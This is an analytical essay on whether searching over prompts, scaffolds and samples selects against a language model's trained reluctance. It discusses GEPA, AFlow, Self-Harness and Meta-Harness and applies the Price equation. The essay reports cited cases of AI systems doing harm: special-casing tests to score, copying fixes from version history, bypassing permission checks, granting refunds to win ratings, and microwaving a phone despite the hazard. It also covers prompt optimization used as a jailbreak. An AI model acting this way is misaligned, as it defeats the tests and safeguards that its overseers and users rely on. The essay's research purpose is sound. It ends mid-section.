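# Does searching for better prompts, scaffolds and samples select against a model's trained values?

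## What is searched over, and what a trained value is

People use a large language model as part of a larger system. The model itself is a set of numerical weights, which its developer determines during training. The input it receives is called its context, and includes the system prompt that a company writes, the text of the task, notes saved from earlier work, and the output of tools. The scaffold is a program around the model that assembles this context, gives the model tools and memory, and combines its outputs into a result. Many papers from 2026 call this program a harness. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists sandboxes, validators, permission boundaries and the loop that keeps the model running among the harness's parts.

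Changing a model's weights takes far more resources than changing its context, so people who want better results often try many prompts, scaffolds, or samples from one prompt, and keep whatever scores best on the task. But training has given the model dispositions that sometimes lower its score. The search might therefore select contexts in which those dispositions no longer show, even if no one intended that.

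### Trained reluctance

A trained reluctance is a tendency, learned in training, to decline, hold back, ask first or avoid a shortcut in some situations. The familiar case is refusing a harmful request, such as one for instructions on making a nerve agent.

Another trained value is asking before taking an irreversible action. The October edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who wants a desktop cleaned up and an assistant that deletes all the files. Its remedy is for the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate.

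In the last example, a model has to write a function that passes a set of tests, but it cannot find a general solution. It could special-case the tests by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. This is a shortcut, which from here on means a way of scoring well without doing what the task intended. A model that is reluctant to special-case reports that it has failed instead.

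These dispositions come from deliberate training, though often indirectly. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes supervised training on conversations in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gives advice in line with the company's constitution, its statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have. The user faces the dilemma in this training data, while the evaluation Anthropic cares about puts the AI itself in a dilemma. Anthropic chose this mismatch on purpose, because improvement on a situation unlike the training data is better evidence that the lesson will carry over to other situations. The strength of a reluctance in a given context therefore has to be measured, since a search may reach contexts that training didn't cover.

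Developers also don't want the reluctance everywhere. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects a model working on its own to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. An assistant that asks permission for every step has also failed, so asking less often is a loss only where the developer wanted the model to ask.

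Two numbers describe the first kind of reluctance. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a system declines, and the attack success rate is the share that it carries out. They need not add up to 100%. For example, a system that receives 200 harmful requests, declines 150, carries out 30 and gives useless answers to the other 20 has a refusal rate of 75% and an attack success rate of 15%. If a better scaffold turns the useless answers into working ones, the attack success rate rises to 25% and the refusal rate stays the same. The system is then more dangerous because it is more competent, though it is just as reluctant. Finding out whether optimization weakens a trained value therefore requires both numbers, or at least knowing which one a paper reports.

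For the other two examples, a researcher has to stage a situation, such as a task with a destructive step or a coding problem whose tests a model can cheat, and count how often the system asks or abstains.

### Searching over prompts

Every search needs a verifier, which is the test, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a success. The verifier may be a set of unit tests for code, a comparison with the known answer for a mathematics problem, or another language model with a marking scheme for an essay.

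A prompt optimizer is a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that relies on a language model to read records of failures and draw lessons from them. The optimizer starts with a pool of one candidate, the system with its original prompt.

In each round, GEPA picks a candidate from the pool and runs it on a small batch of training tasks, recording a full trace of the model's reasoning, tool calls and outputs. The verifier returns a score and, where it can, text such as a compiler's error message. A language model then reads all of this along with the current prompt, attributes the successes and failures to particular instructions, and writes a revised prompt. GEPA runs the revision on the same batch and discards it unless the average score rises. If it does, GEPA adds the revision to the pool,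 records its parent, and scores it on a separate validation set. When GEPA has used up its budget of runs, it returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set.

To choose which candidate to rewrite, GEPA records which candidates have the best score on each validation task. It drops any candidate that another one dominates and samples from the rest, known as the Pareto front, favouring those that lead on more tasks. Always rewriting the current overall leader works badly because the search keeps refining one idea. On four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, that method gained 6.05 points over the starting prompts, while sampling from the front gained 12.44. Under GEPA's method, a prompt with a mediocre average stays eligible for rewriting as long as it leads on at least one task, even if it leads there because it persuades the model to drop some hesitation.

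The resulting prompts are long and specific. One system answers questions by searching documents twice. Its starting prompt was one line asking for a query. GEPA's final version was a page long, with observations about what the first search tends to miss and worked examples of how to find it.

Agrawal and colleagues also trained the same model on the same tasks with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the weights. Across six tasks, the average score was 45.23 with the original prompts, 48.91 after GRPO with 24,000 runs per task, and 54.85 after GEPA with about 3,900 runs on average. GRPO did best on one of the six, a set of competition mathematics problems. Their main GRPO runs trained only a small add-on to the weights, which takes less compute than full training, but they report a similar result with full training. A search over text can therefore be a substantial intervention,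 since on these tasks it raised the average score more than a fair amount of training did.

### Searching over scaffolds

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) varies the structure of the system, which a prompt optimizer leaves fixed. It searches over workflows, which are Python programs that call a language model several times, each time with its own prompt, and pass results from one call to the next. The search changes the prompts and the code but holds the model, its randomness setting and its output format constant. It can also use ready-made parts, such as one that combines several answers or one that reviews an answer and revises it.

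The method is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of options and spends more effort on the promising branches. Each point in AFlow's tree is a complete workflow. The search begins with a blank template, which AFlow runs five times on a fifth of the data in order to find the problems whose scores vary most; these become the validation set. Then it repeats a cycle. It selects an existing workflow $i$, out of the $n$ under consideration, with probability

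$$P(i) = \lambda\,\frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha(s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

where $s_i$ is the workflow's score, $s_{\max}$ the best score so far, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$. The first term spreads a fifth of the probability evenly. The second divides the remainder so that higher scores get more. The blank template always stays among the options, so the search can start afresh at any round.

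A language model then receives the selected workflow and a log of earlier changes to it, including whether each one helped, and makes one more change. AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the validation set and averages the scores. It then records the change and its outcome in the selected workflow's log, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake when the search returns to that branch. For example, on a set of school mathematics problems, round 5 added a review step that changed finished answers without any reasoning. Accuracy fell, and the best workflow came from other branches. The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if the top workflows stop improving.

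GPT-4o-mini averaged 72.8 over six benchmarks when asked directly and 80.3 when run in AFlow's workflows. One 20-round AFlow search cost only about 44 US dollars, according to *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025), which ran AFlow for comparison with its own method.

By 2026 researchers were searching over the entire scaffold of an agent, a system that uses tools to work through a long task by itself. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the model rewrite its own scaffold. The procedure runs the current scaffold on a set of tasks and groups the failures by what the verifier rejected and what the agent did to cause the rejection. The same model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one group of failures. The model's instructions list behaviours that led to passes, which each edit should preserve.

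An acceptance rule decides which edits survive. The experimenters split the tasks into a held-in set, whose failures the model gets to see, and a held-out set, whose failures it never sees. Write $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{ho}}$ for the change in the number of passes on each. An edit survives only if

$$\Delta_{\text{in}} \ge 0, \qquad \Delta_{\text{ho}} \ge 0, \qquad \max(\Delta_{\text{in}}, \Delta_{\text{ho}}) > 0.$$

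An edit survives only if neither count falls and at least one rises. The procedure merges all surviving edits into the next version of the scaffold and starts again. The chain of earlier versions behind the current scaffold is its lineage.

The gains vary widely. The model GLM-5 went from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a benchmark of errands across several applications, but only from 48.5% to 50.0% on the held-out part of a software-repair benchmark. That part has 33 tasks with two attempts each, so the second gain is one extra pass in 66 attempts.

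"Non-regression" also guarantees less than the name suggests. The rule compares totals, so a new scaffold may fail a task that the old one passed if it makes up the number on other tasks. The rule also covers only what the benchmark tests. Several of the edits that survived push the agent to produce something sooner. One tells it to create a first version of the required output as early as possible, and another forbids more than three exploratory steps in a row without a change or a decisive conclusion. This is sensible advice in a benchmark container, where the agent has nobody to consult. If the same instructions also made a model less inclined to stop and ask in other settings, the pass count would not show it. Zhang and colleagues concede that higher-stakes changes to a scaffold would need stronger gates than pass rates alone.

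*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses an outside coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, to rewrite the scaffold. The agent gets a folder with the code, scores and full traces of every earlier candidate, and a typical run tries about 60 scaffolds in 20 iterations. In a text-classification test, the best scaffold reached 41.3% accuracy when the agent saw only code and scores, and 56.7% when it could also read the traces. An optimizer that reads traces can see why a run scored badly, including when the reason was that the model hesitated.

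### Searching over samples

The simplest search changes no text at all. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws $N$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_N$ for one request $x$, a verifier $v$ scores each of them, and the system returns

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le N} v(x, y_i).$$

Searching over samples works because a language model normally picks each word with some randomness, so the same prompt yields different outputs. Every sample comes from the same model in the same context, and selection only determines which one is returned. The search has no effect after that, whereas an optimized prompt stays in place for later users.

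The method is limited by how much the samples vary and how well the verifier judges them. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) used it as a baseline on 40 software bugs, with Gemini 3.8 Flash in a deliberately bare scaffold. A single attempt solved two of the 40. Picking the best of three attempts, without access to the hidden tests that determine the true result, also solved two and used more than twice as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The scaffold overflowed the model's context in the same way on every attempt, so the extra attempts added little.

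### How common scaffold search has become

Early prompt search, in systems such as ProTeGi and OPRO, had a language model propose new wordings for a fixed task and kept the good ones. DSPy extended this to pipelines of several prompts, though a person still had to lay out the pipeline. Automated Design of Agentic Systems (2024) had a model write whole agents as code, and AFlow aimed in part to search the same space more efficiently. Meanwhile, engineers were running the same search by hand, trying prompts and retry rules and keeping what worked. Lee and colleagues describe their system as automating that practice. They think this automation became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough.

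After that, scaffold search spread fast. Shah and Kathrotia tabulate more than a dozen systems that rewrite agent scaffolds for software, web search, graphical interfaces and robots. *HERO* (2026), an October paper on program generation, already treats Meta-Harness as an established method to compare against. In that comparison, GPT-5 proposes three new scaffolds per iteration, and performance on the task data determines the winner. Counting research papers doesn't show how many products run on searched scaffolds, and it misses searches done by hand, which leave no publication.

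### What the searches have in common

Lee and colleagues write the goal of scaffold search as

$$H^{*} = \arg\max_{H}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(\tau, x)\,],$$

where $H$ is a scaffold, $x$ a task, $\tau$ the record of a run and $r$ the score. Put a prompt in place of $H$ and the formula describes GEPA. In best-of-N the maximum runs over the outputs to one request. The weights are not among the things that vary. *AutoDesign* (2026), which applies scaffold search to long design tasks, is explicit that the model's parameters stay fixed and that the optimization acts on the system around it.

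The formula also doesn't include trained reluctance. If two prompts both score 70, and the model deletes files without asking under one of them, the score gives no basis for choosing the other. If the prompt that leads to the deletions scores 71 instead, the search selects it.

Agrawal and colleagues show how completely the score sets the direction of the search. They used the same GEPA loop that had raised scores elsewhere, but inverted the score to reward prompts that made a model fail at competition mathematics while still stating the task correctly. The search found a prompt that mixed remarks about honey and the length of the Nile into the instructions, and GPT-5 Mini's success rate fell from 76% to 10%.

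Designers can put more into the score. Meta-Harness can weigh accuracy against the amount of context used, and one of GEPA's six tasks involves delegating work to another model without revealing private information. Shah and Kathrotia add a cap on running costs and a non-regression gate. But designers can only include what they have thought of and found a way to measure. Shah and Kathrotia warn that without such a measure, a search that selects whatever scores highest will amplify any shortcut the test environment leaves open. For example, a coding agent can read a project's version history and copy the fix that a human programmer made.

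### Two kinds of erosion

The claim that optimization has weakened a model's values can mean erosion in the system or erosion in the weights. Erosion in the system means that the deployed model and its context together show the trained reluctance less often, though the weights are unchanged. If further training has weakened the reluctance, that is erosion in the weights. The searches described above don't change the weights, so they can directly cause only erosion in the system.

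Restoring the original prompt shows whether a change in behavior came from the prompt alone or also from the weights. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests under its original prompt, and 60% under a new prompt after a period of optimization. If the refusal rate returns to 90% when we restore the original prompt, the new prompt caused the drop. If it rises only to 70%, the weights have changed too. The source of a change is easy to identify in Self-Harness because the model and the verifier stay fixed, so any change in the results beyond sampling noise has to come from the scaffold. It is harder to identify in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026), which trains the weights and edits the scaffold together, so a drop in refusals could come from either.

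Some safeguards against harmful actions are outside the model's weights. For example, a scaffold may require a human's approval before any deletion, regardless of what the model would have done. Zhang and colleagues include permission policies like this in their definition of a harness. A search that can edit such a policy could remove it, making the deployed system less safe without changing the model's own trained reluctance to cause harm. Measurements of whole systems can easily confuse the loss of a safeguard with a change in the model's values.

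Erosion in the system matters even though restoring the old prompt undoes it, because people use the system and may never use the bare model under its original prompt. Searched contexts can also affect other models. Prompts that GEPA optimized with Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a model from another company, by 9 points without any alteration, and a single Meta-Harness scaffold improved mathematical reasoning in five models that were not used in the search. These experiments measured task scores, so we can only guess whether an effect on reluctance would transfer in the same way. Erosion in the system could also reach the weights. Shah and Kathrotia list distilling evolved scaffold behaviour back into a model as an open research direction, which means training the model to behave without the scaffold as it behaved within it. If a search had found a context in which the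 model no longer asks before deleting, that training could teach it not to ask in any context.

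## The view that searching for success selects against trained reluctance

Several groups of researchers think that searches for task success will tend to weaken trained reluctance in the deployed system. The strongest case for their view has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model shows a trained reluctance more often in some contexts than in others.
2. Reluctance sometimes costs score, because a refusal, a question or an honest report of failure can count as a failed attempt.
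3. The search keeps the contexts that score high and drops the others.
4. Nothing in the score pays for reluctance, so nothing makes up for this cost.
5. Therefore the context that wins the search will tend to show less reluctance than the average context the search tried.

Two of these premises can be checked without an experiment. GEPA, AFlow and best-of-N sampling keep high scorers by design, and the scoring rule usually shows whether holding back earns credit. The exception is when a human or a language model acts as judge, since a judge may favour caution without being told to. The premises that contexts differ and that reluctance lowers scores are empirical, and could hold for one model and benchmark but not another.

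Contexts presumably affect behaviour, since people write instructions to change it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that cheating is quite common when AI systems work on very difficult tasks in long-running scaffolds. But this is one practitioner's experience, and both the tasks and the scaffolds differ from everyday use, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the context.

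Searching for higher scores can select against reluctance directly or as a side effect. It does so directly only if the scored tasks trigger the reluctance. For example, a model that won't special-case tests fails every coding problem it can't solve honestly, so a prompt that removes this reluctance raises the score. The side effect can occur even on a mathematics benchmark that contains no harmful requests. An instruction like "always give a complete answer" might raise the mathematics score and also make the deployed system refuse fewer harmful requests.

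Animal breeding can produce this kind of side effect. Starting in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) retells the case and uses "hitchhiker" for a trait that rises or falls under selection even though the reward doesn't target it.

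### The Price equation

An equation that George Price published in 1970 for evolutionary biology makes the argument exact. Here, the population is the set of candidate prompts or scaffolds. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives the equation in a few lines.

Let $q_i$ be the share of candidate $i$ in the current population, and $z_i$ its reluctance rate, meaning how often the system refuses, asks or abstains in a fixed set of test situations. Let $w_i$ be the candidate's fitness and $\bar w$ the average fitness. The descendants of candidate $i$ then make up a share $q_i' = q_i w_i / \bar w$ of the next population. They may differ from their parent, because the optimizer rewrites candidates, so let $\Delta z_i$ be the average reluctance of the descendants minus that of the parent. The average reluctance of the population changes by

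$$\Delta \bar z = \sum_i q_i'(z_i + \Delta z_i) - \sum_i q_i z_i = \sum_i (q_i' - q_i)\,z_i + \sum_i q_i'\,\Delta z_i ,$$

which in statistical notation is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

The covariance term is the effect of selection, and it is negative when more reluctant candidates leave fewer descendants. The other term is the effect of the optimizer's rewrites of the survivors, and it can have either sign. GEPA's language model may add a caution that the parent prompt lacked, or it may read a trace in which hesitation lost a point and write an instruction not to hesitate. Such an instruction reduces reluctance even if the search has only one candidate to choose from.

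The derivation doesn't require the population to be alive. A later paper by Frank, *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), applies the equation to learning algorithms and notes that it holds whatever the values are and however they change. Lee Altenberg had already applied it in 1995 to genetic algorithms, which breed candidate solutions much as a prompt optimizer breeds prompts.

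Frank defines fitness by the share of descendants a candidate leaves. A prompt's fitness therefore depends on both its score and how the search uses that score.

### Five prompts

Suppose a search has tried five prompts, with an average reluctance of 10% and an average score of 61.2. The table shows each prompt's share of the next population under three selection rules. The first gives each prompt descendants in proportion to its score, the second uses the formula by which AFlow picks a workflow to rewrite (with scores in percentage points), and the third keeps only the top scorer.

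| Prompt | Reluctance | Score | Share, proportional | Share, AFlow's formula | Share, winner only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 58 | 19.0% | 7.2% | 0% |
| B | 15% | 60 | 19.6% | 11.1% | 0% |
| C | 10% | 61 | 19.9% | 14.6% | 0% |
| D | 5% | 63 | 20.6% | 27.7% | 0% |
| E | 0% | 64 | 20.9% | 39.3% | 100% |
| **Average reluctance afterwards** | | | 9.8% | 6.0% | 0% |

The covariance between score and reluctance is the average product of their deviations from the mean:

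$$\frac{(-3.2)(10) + (-1.2)(5) + (-0.2)(0) + (1.8)(-5) + (2.8)(-10)}{5} = \frac{-75}{5} = -15.$$

If the prompts leave descendants in proportion to their scores, average reluctance changes by $-15/61.2$, or about a quarter of a percentage point, which is too small to notice. Selecting only the winner has a much larger effect, even with the same scores. Prompt E then has a fitness of 5 and the others 0, so the average fitness is 1. The average of $w_i z_i$ is 0, the covariance is $0 - 1 \times 10 = -10$, and reluctance falls by the full 10 points. People normally deploy only the top scorer, so the larger figure is the relevant one for users.

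If the optimizer then rewrites prompt E and the new version has a reluctance of 3%, the rewriting term is +3 and the total change is −7.

If we instead assign the same five scores to the prompts at random, a prompt's score is unrelated to its reluctance. Each prompt then has a one-in-five chance of winning, so the winner's expected reluctance is $(20 + 15 + 10 + 5 + 0)/5 = 10\%$, and the expected change is zero.

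A single search will still usually change reluctance. Unless prompt C wins, the winner's reluctance is 5 or 10 points away from the average, and in two searches out of five it is lower. Biologists call such random change drift. Because of drift, one optimized system that refuses less than the average candidate is weak evidence of selection. Many repeated searches, or the candidates that the search rejected, would provide better evidence.

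Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, propose a measurement that uses the rejected candidates. If $r_k$ is the risk of candidate $k$, such as its rate of harmful actions, and $q_k$ and $p_k$ are its weights before and after selection, the shift that selection causes is

$$\Delta_{\text{sel}} = \sum_k p_k r_k - \sum_k q_k r_k .$$

This is the selection term of the Price equation, with risk in place of reluctance. In their illustration, two proposals have harmful-action rates of 10% and 30%, and a search that always accepts the more harmful one raises the rate 10 percentage points above the 20% average. To measure this in a real search, a developer would have to keep the losing candidates and test them under the same conditions as the winner, which they have little reason to do if they only want the winner.

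The Price equation cannot show that the conclusion about prompts is true. Frank quotes critics who dismiss it as a tautology. He agrees that it is an identity, but values it for separating selection from everything else that changes a population. For prompt search, it turns a general worry into a question about the sign and size of the covariance between score and reluctance. The answer holds for only one round, because the optimizer then rewrites the surviving prompts, and score and reluctance may be related differently in the new population.

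Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, so their results apply to prompt search only by analogy. They trained a small model on four-option arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer in the prompt, and rewarded only correct answers in every run. When at least half the training suggestions were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When only 10% or 25% of the training suggestions were right, wrong suggestions had almost no effect on it. A random guess is right 25% of the time, so the model learned to follow suggestions only when doing so helped its score.

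### Why nobody has to intend the loss

A developer can pick prompt E over prompt A for its higher score without knowing how often the model is reluctant under either. The choice can still change that rate unintentionally, just as Belyaev bred foxes for tameness and some also developed floppy ears.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) coined the term "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. They stress that it can arise as a side effect of routine improvement, without an outside attacker. In one simulation, a customer service agent that kept records of past interactions granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. The rating measured customer satisfaction, not whether the refund was justified.

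A search aimed at harm selects against reluctance directly, because its score measures the absence of reluctance. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary prompt optimizers to search for unsafe output, and they found it. If fitness $w$ is a constant minus the reluctance rate $z$, then $\operatorname{Cov}(w, z) = -\operatorname{Var}(z)$, which is negative whenever the candidates differ in reluctance. In a search for better code or mathematics, the covariance could be negative, zero or positive, depending on what the tasks penalise.

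A successful attack therefore supports only part of the argument. It shows that reluctance depends on context, since some context removes it, but gives no reason to think that a search for task success would find that context.

### Who makes the argument

Parts of the argument predate language models that use tools. Shao and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman on the tension between control and creativity in open-ended AI, which keeps generating new behaviour. Shao and colleagues appear to have been the first to state the argument clearly for systems built on language models. They asked whether optimizing a workflow purely for performance could make it less safe even when it looks innocuous, and reported that refusals fell after an AFlow search on programming exercises.

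However, they attribute that fall to how the winning workflow chose its answers. It made three independent attempts at each task and then selected one. When a request was harmful, this selection step tended to favor more detailed attempts, which were also more harmful. The step helps with ordinary programming, and the fall in refusals was a side effect. The result supports the conclusion that a task search can reduce refusals, but it doesn't show that the search removed refusals because they lowered the score.

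Gong and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument, framing it in terms of variation, selection and inheritance. In their running example, a coding agent completes a repair by bypassing a permission check. The agent earns a high task score, stores the trick as a reusable skill and applies it in later work. An evaluator that rewards finished tasks and overlooks permission violations may keep favouring such updates. The example is hypothetical, and they present the mechanism as something to test for.

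Fu and colleagues raise a related worry in their survey of code as a scaffold. They think the hard problem is whether a scaffold can improve itself without, among other things, weakening safety. Their examples include a new tool definition that saves tokens but loosens permission boundaries, and a new verifier that raises the pass rate by accepting underspecified solutions. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, argue more generally that any guardrail or permission check that a search can edit becomes an "optimizable target", though much of their analysis concerns deliberate attacks. Both papers are mainly about safeguards in the scaffold, but the selection argument also applies to those safeguards, since a permission check can lower the score just as a model's scruple can.

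On the forum LessWrong, *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* makes the argument about shortcuts. If GEPA's optimizer finds that cheating earns reward, it will write an instruction to cheat into the prompt. The post describes this as encouraging because the instruction should be in plain English, which a person can read, and it predicts a similar benefit from searches over scaffolds. This helps when the prompt tells the model to special-case the tests, but much less when the prompt only says "always give a complete answer" and refusals fall as an unstated side effect.

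### Whether reluctance varies and costs score within the range searched

The weakest step is the claim that reluctance varies among the candidates a search tries and lowers their scores. Some possible prompt may remove a reluctance entirely, but an optimizer working on document search might never write anything like it. If every candidate refuses 99% of harmful requests, choosing among them doesn't change the refusal rate. Soubki and colleagues similarly note that in their simulation, a trait that no output displays cannot rise or fall, however well it would correlate with reward.

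A rough formula shows how much variation the argument needs. Suppose that score and reluctance follow a joint normal distribution across $N$ candidates, with correlation $\rho$, and that the reluctance rate has standard deviation $\sigma_z$. If the search keeps only the top scorer, its expected difference from the average reluctance is

$$\operatorname{E}(z_{\text{winner}}) - \bar z = \rho\,\sigma_z\,m_N ,$$

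where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.16 for 5 candidates and 2.3 for 60, roughly the number of scaffolds in a typical Meta-Harness run. With 60 candidates, a correlation of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 7 points, the winner is about 8 points less reluctant than the average. With a correlation of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference is less than a quarter of a point. Going from 5 candidates to 60 only doubles the effect, so the outcome depends much more on $\rho$ and $\sigma_z$ than on the length of the search.

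Score and reluctance have a correlation of −0.99 across the five prompts above, which is unrealistically strong. Real prompts also differ in their facts, examples and required output format, all of which affect the score. Noise weakens the correlation further. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a pass rate near 61% has a standard error of about 5 points, while the scores in the example have a standard deviation of about 2. If noise of that size affected each prompt independently, the correlation between measured score and reluctance would weaken to about −0.4. Selection would still favour less reluctant prompts, but the effect could easily fail to appear in a single search.

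Small shifts might add up over many rounds, since each rewrite creates new variation for the search to select from, but only if the covariance stays negative. In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked features of a model's internal activity as it learned to solve word problems. Features that initially correlated positively with reward generally rose and those that correlated negatively generally fell, but both levelled off after about three to five of the 20 training steps, while the model's accuracy kept improving. If prompt search behaves similarly, any loss of trained reluctance would happen mostly in the early rounds and then level off.

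How much reluctance lowers a model's score probably also depends on the kind of reluctance. Avoiding shortcuts lowers the score whenever a model can game the tests but can't solve the problem honestly, so the argument is strongest there. Repeated sampling strengthens the selection, because enough samples will include a shortcut that the model rarely takes, and the verifier will accept it. Asking before acting lowers the score on a benchmark where nobody answers. But where hasty actions ruin the task, a model that checks first may score higher, and the same search would then make it more cautious. Refusing harmful requests should barely lower the score on ordinary task sets, which contain few such requests. For refusals, the argument therefore depends almost entirely on side effects, whose direction nobody can predict from the scoring rule.

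## The view that search leaves trained values largely in place

The opposing view is that search that optimizes for task success rarely weakens a trained reluctance, and that what looks like weakening is often the model doing what its developer asked. No single paper makes the whole case, which draws on research on scaffolds, coding agents and further training of the weights. The research on weights applies only indirectly to prompt search.

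### Most tasks give the search nothing to select

A set of mathematics problems contains no requests for weapons and no files to delete, so a model's tendency to refuse harmful tasks can't lower its score. The selection term of the Price equation should therefore be zero.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, prove a version of this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The training rewards correct answers and penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that the model can respond to an input $x$ along several paths $r$, and that path $r$ succeeds with probability $g_x(r)$ and is safe with probability $s_x(r)$. The optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each path by $w_x(r) =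 e^{g_x(r)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The average safety on that input therefore changes by

$$\Delta \bar s_x = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s_x, w_x)}{\operatorname{E}[w_x]} .$$

The same selection term applies here, with paths in place of prompts. If success and safety are independent, the change is zero. Cho and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5 models trained this way on mathematics or code stayed as safe as before or became safer on five sets of harmful prompts.

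Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, seems riskier. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning two small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened their safety. Cho and colleagues trained on the same problems but used different models, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, the results fit the idea that selecting among a model's own outputs does less damage than training it to imitate someone else's.

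Scaffolds may also differ too little in safety for a search to have much effect. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models directly and in three hand-built scaffolds, scoring 60,112 answers on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusal. Two of the scaffolds lowered average safety by only 0.8 percentage points each. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate calls to the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, largely because the split removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. But on the sycophancy questions, the third scaffold lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. A search using one model could therefore find much larger differences in safety between scaffolds than the averages suggest.

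The theorem also leaves out the side effects of a prompt found by search, because it assumes behaviour is adjusted separately for each input, while a prompt applies to every request.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, found this kind of side effect. They studied skills, which are written instructions that the system retrieves and adds to the context for a particular type of task. For each of five models on two benchmarks, a separate model revised a bank of skills over 100 steps, and the search kept the revisions that did best, judged only on harmless tasks. Success on harmless tasks rose by an average of 9.6 points. On harmful requests, the share of runs with at least one unsafe action rose by 4.9 points, and the attack success rate rose by 5.4 points. Every final bank led to more unsafe actions than the bank it started from.

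These rates reflect both the models' reluctance and their competence. In another test, Zhang and colleagues found that the models took unsafe actions in 53.4% of runs when given skills relevant to the harmful request, 43.4% when given random skills from the same bank, and 39.1% when given unrelated text of the same length. The skills' relevance accounts for most of the increase, as we would expect if the skills mainly made the models more capable. The harmless tasks also closely resembled the harmful ones, so this search involved behavior much closer to what the models are reluctant to do than a search on mathematics problems would.

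Even ordinary tasks can accidentally trigger a model's reluctance. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a computer process because the wording sounds violent, and a search then gains points by removing the refusal. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines the equivalent problem in fine-tuning. It looks at when training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse also makes it comply with harmful ones.

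### Obedience is different from erosion

Suppose a developer tells a model to stop asking questions, and it stops. The model is following its developer, as it was trained to do. If a search selects a prompt that changes behaviour in this way, the search has relied on the model's trained values rather than weakened them.

For example, one of the starting prompts in Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, instructs the agent to read the documentation, study the existing code and test its changes from end to end, but allows it to bypass this procedure if a request is clearly exploratory. An agent that skips the tests on such a request is obeying its instructions, because the people responsible for the system gave it permission.

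In one example of erosion from Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a user asks an agent to microwave a mobile phone. Without skills, the agent identifies the hazard and refuses. When its context includes general guidance on carrying out tasks, it still recognises the risk but puts the phone in the microwave and turns it on. The user's request is the same in both runs, and the guidance doesn't tell the agent to ignore hazards.

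To tell the two apart, a developer can check whether anything in the context authorises the new behaviour, and whether developers are allowed to switch off the reluctance at all. An instruction can usually override the default of asking before deleting files, but not the refusal to help with a nerve agent. The developer should also test situations that the instruction doesn't cover. If the coding agent was permitted to skip tests on exploratory requests and starts skipping them on repairs to a live payment system, its behaviour has changed well beyond that permission.

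An instruction like "always give a complete answer" falls in between. If it leads the system to refuse fewer requests for weapons, the model has arguably followed the instruction's wording, but the developer never authorised the result, so it counts as erosion in the system.

After a search, the developer may have neither written nor read the instruction the model follows, which is a problem for the appeal to obedience. A prompt optimizer wrote the instruction, and the search kept it because it raised the score. The scaffold puts it alongside the developer's own instructions, so the model may be unable to tell them apart. It makes sense for a model to defer to a developer who has reasons for an instruction and takes responsibility for it, but an optimizer selects instructions only by their score. A more obedient model may even be easier for a search to change, since a single sentence can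 remove a reluctance. Developers can fairly call the result obedience if they read the winning prompt and approve of what it permits, but not if they deploy it on the basis of its score alone.

### Searching over scaffolds has limits, and people can inspect it

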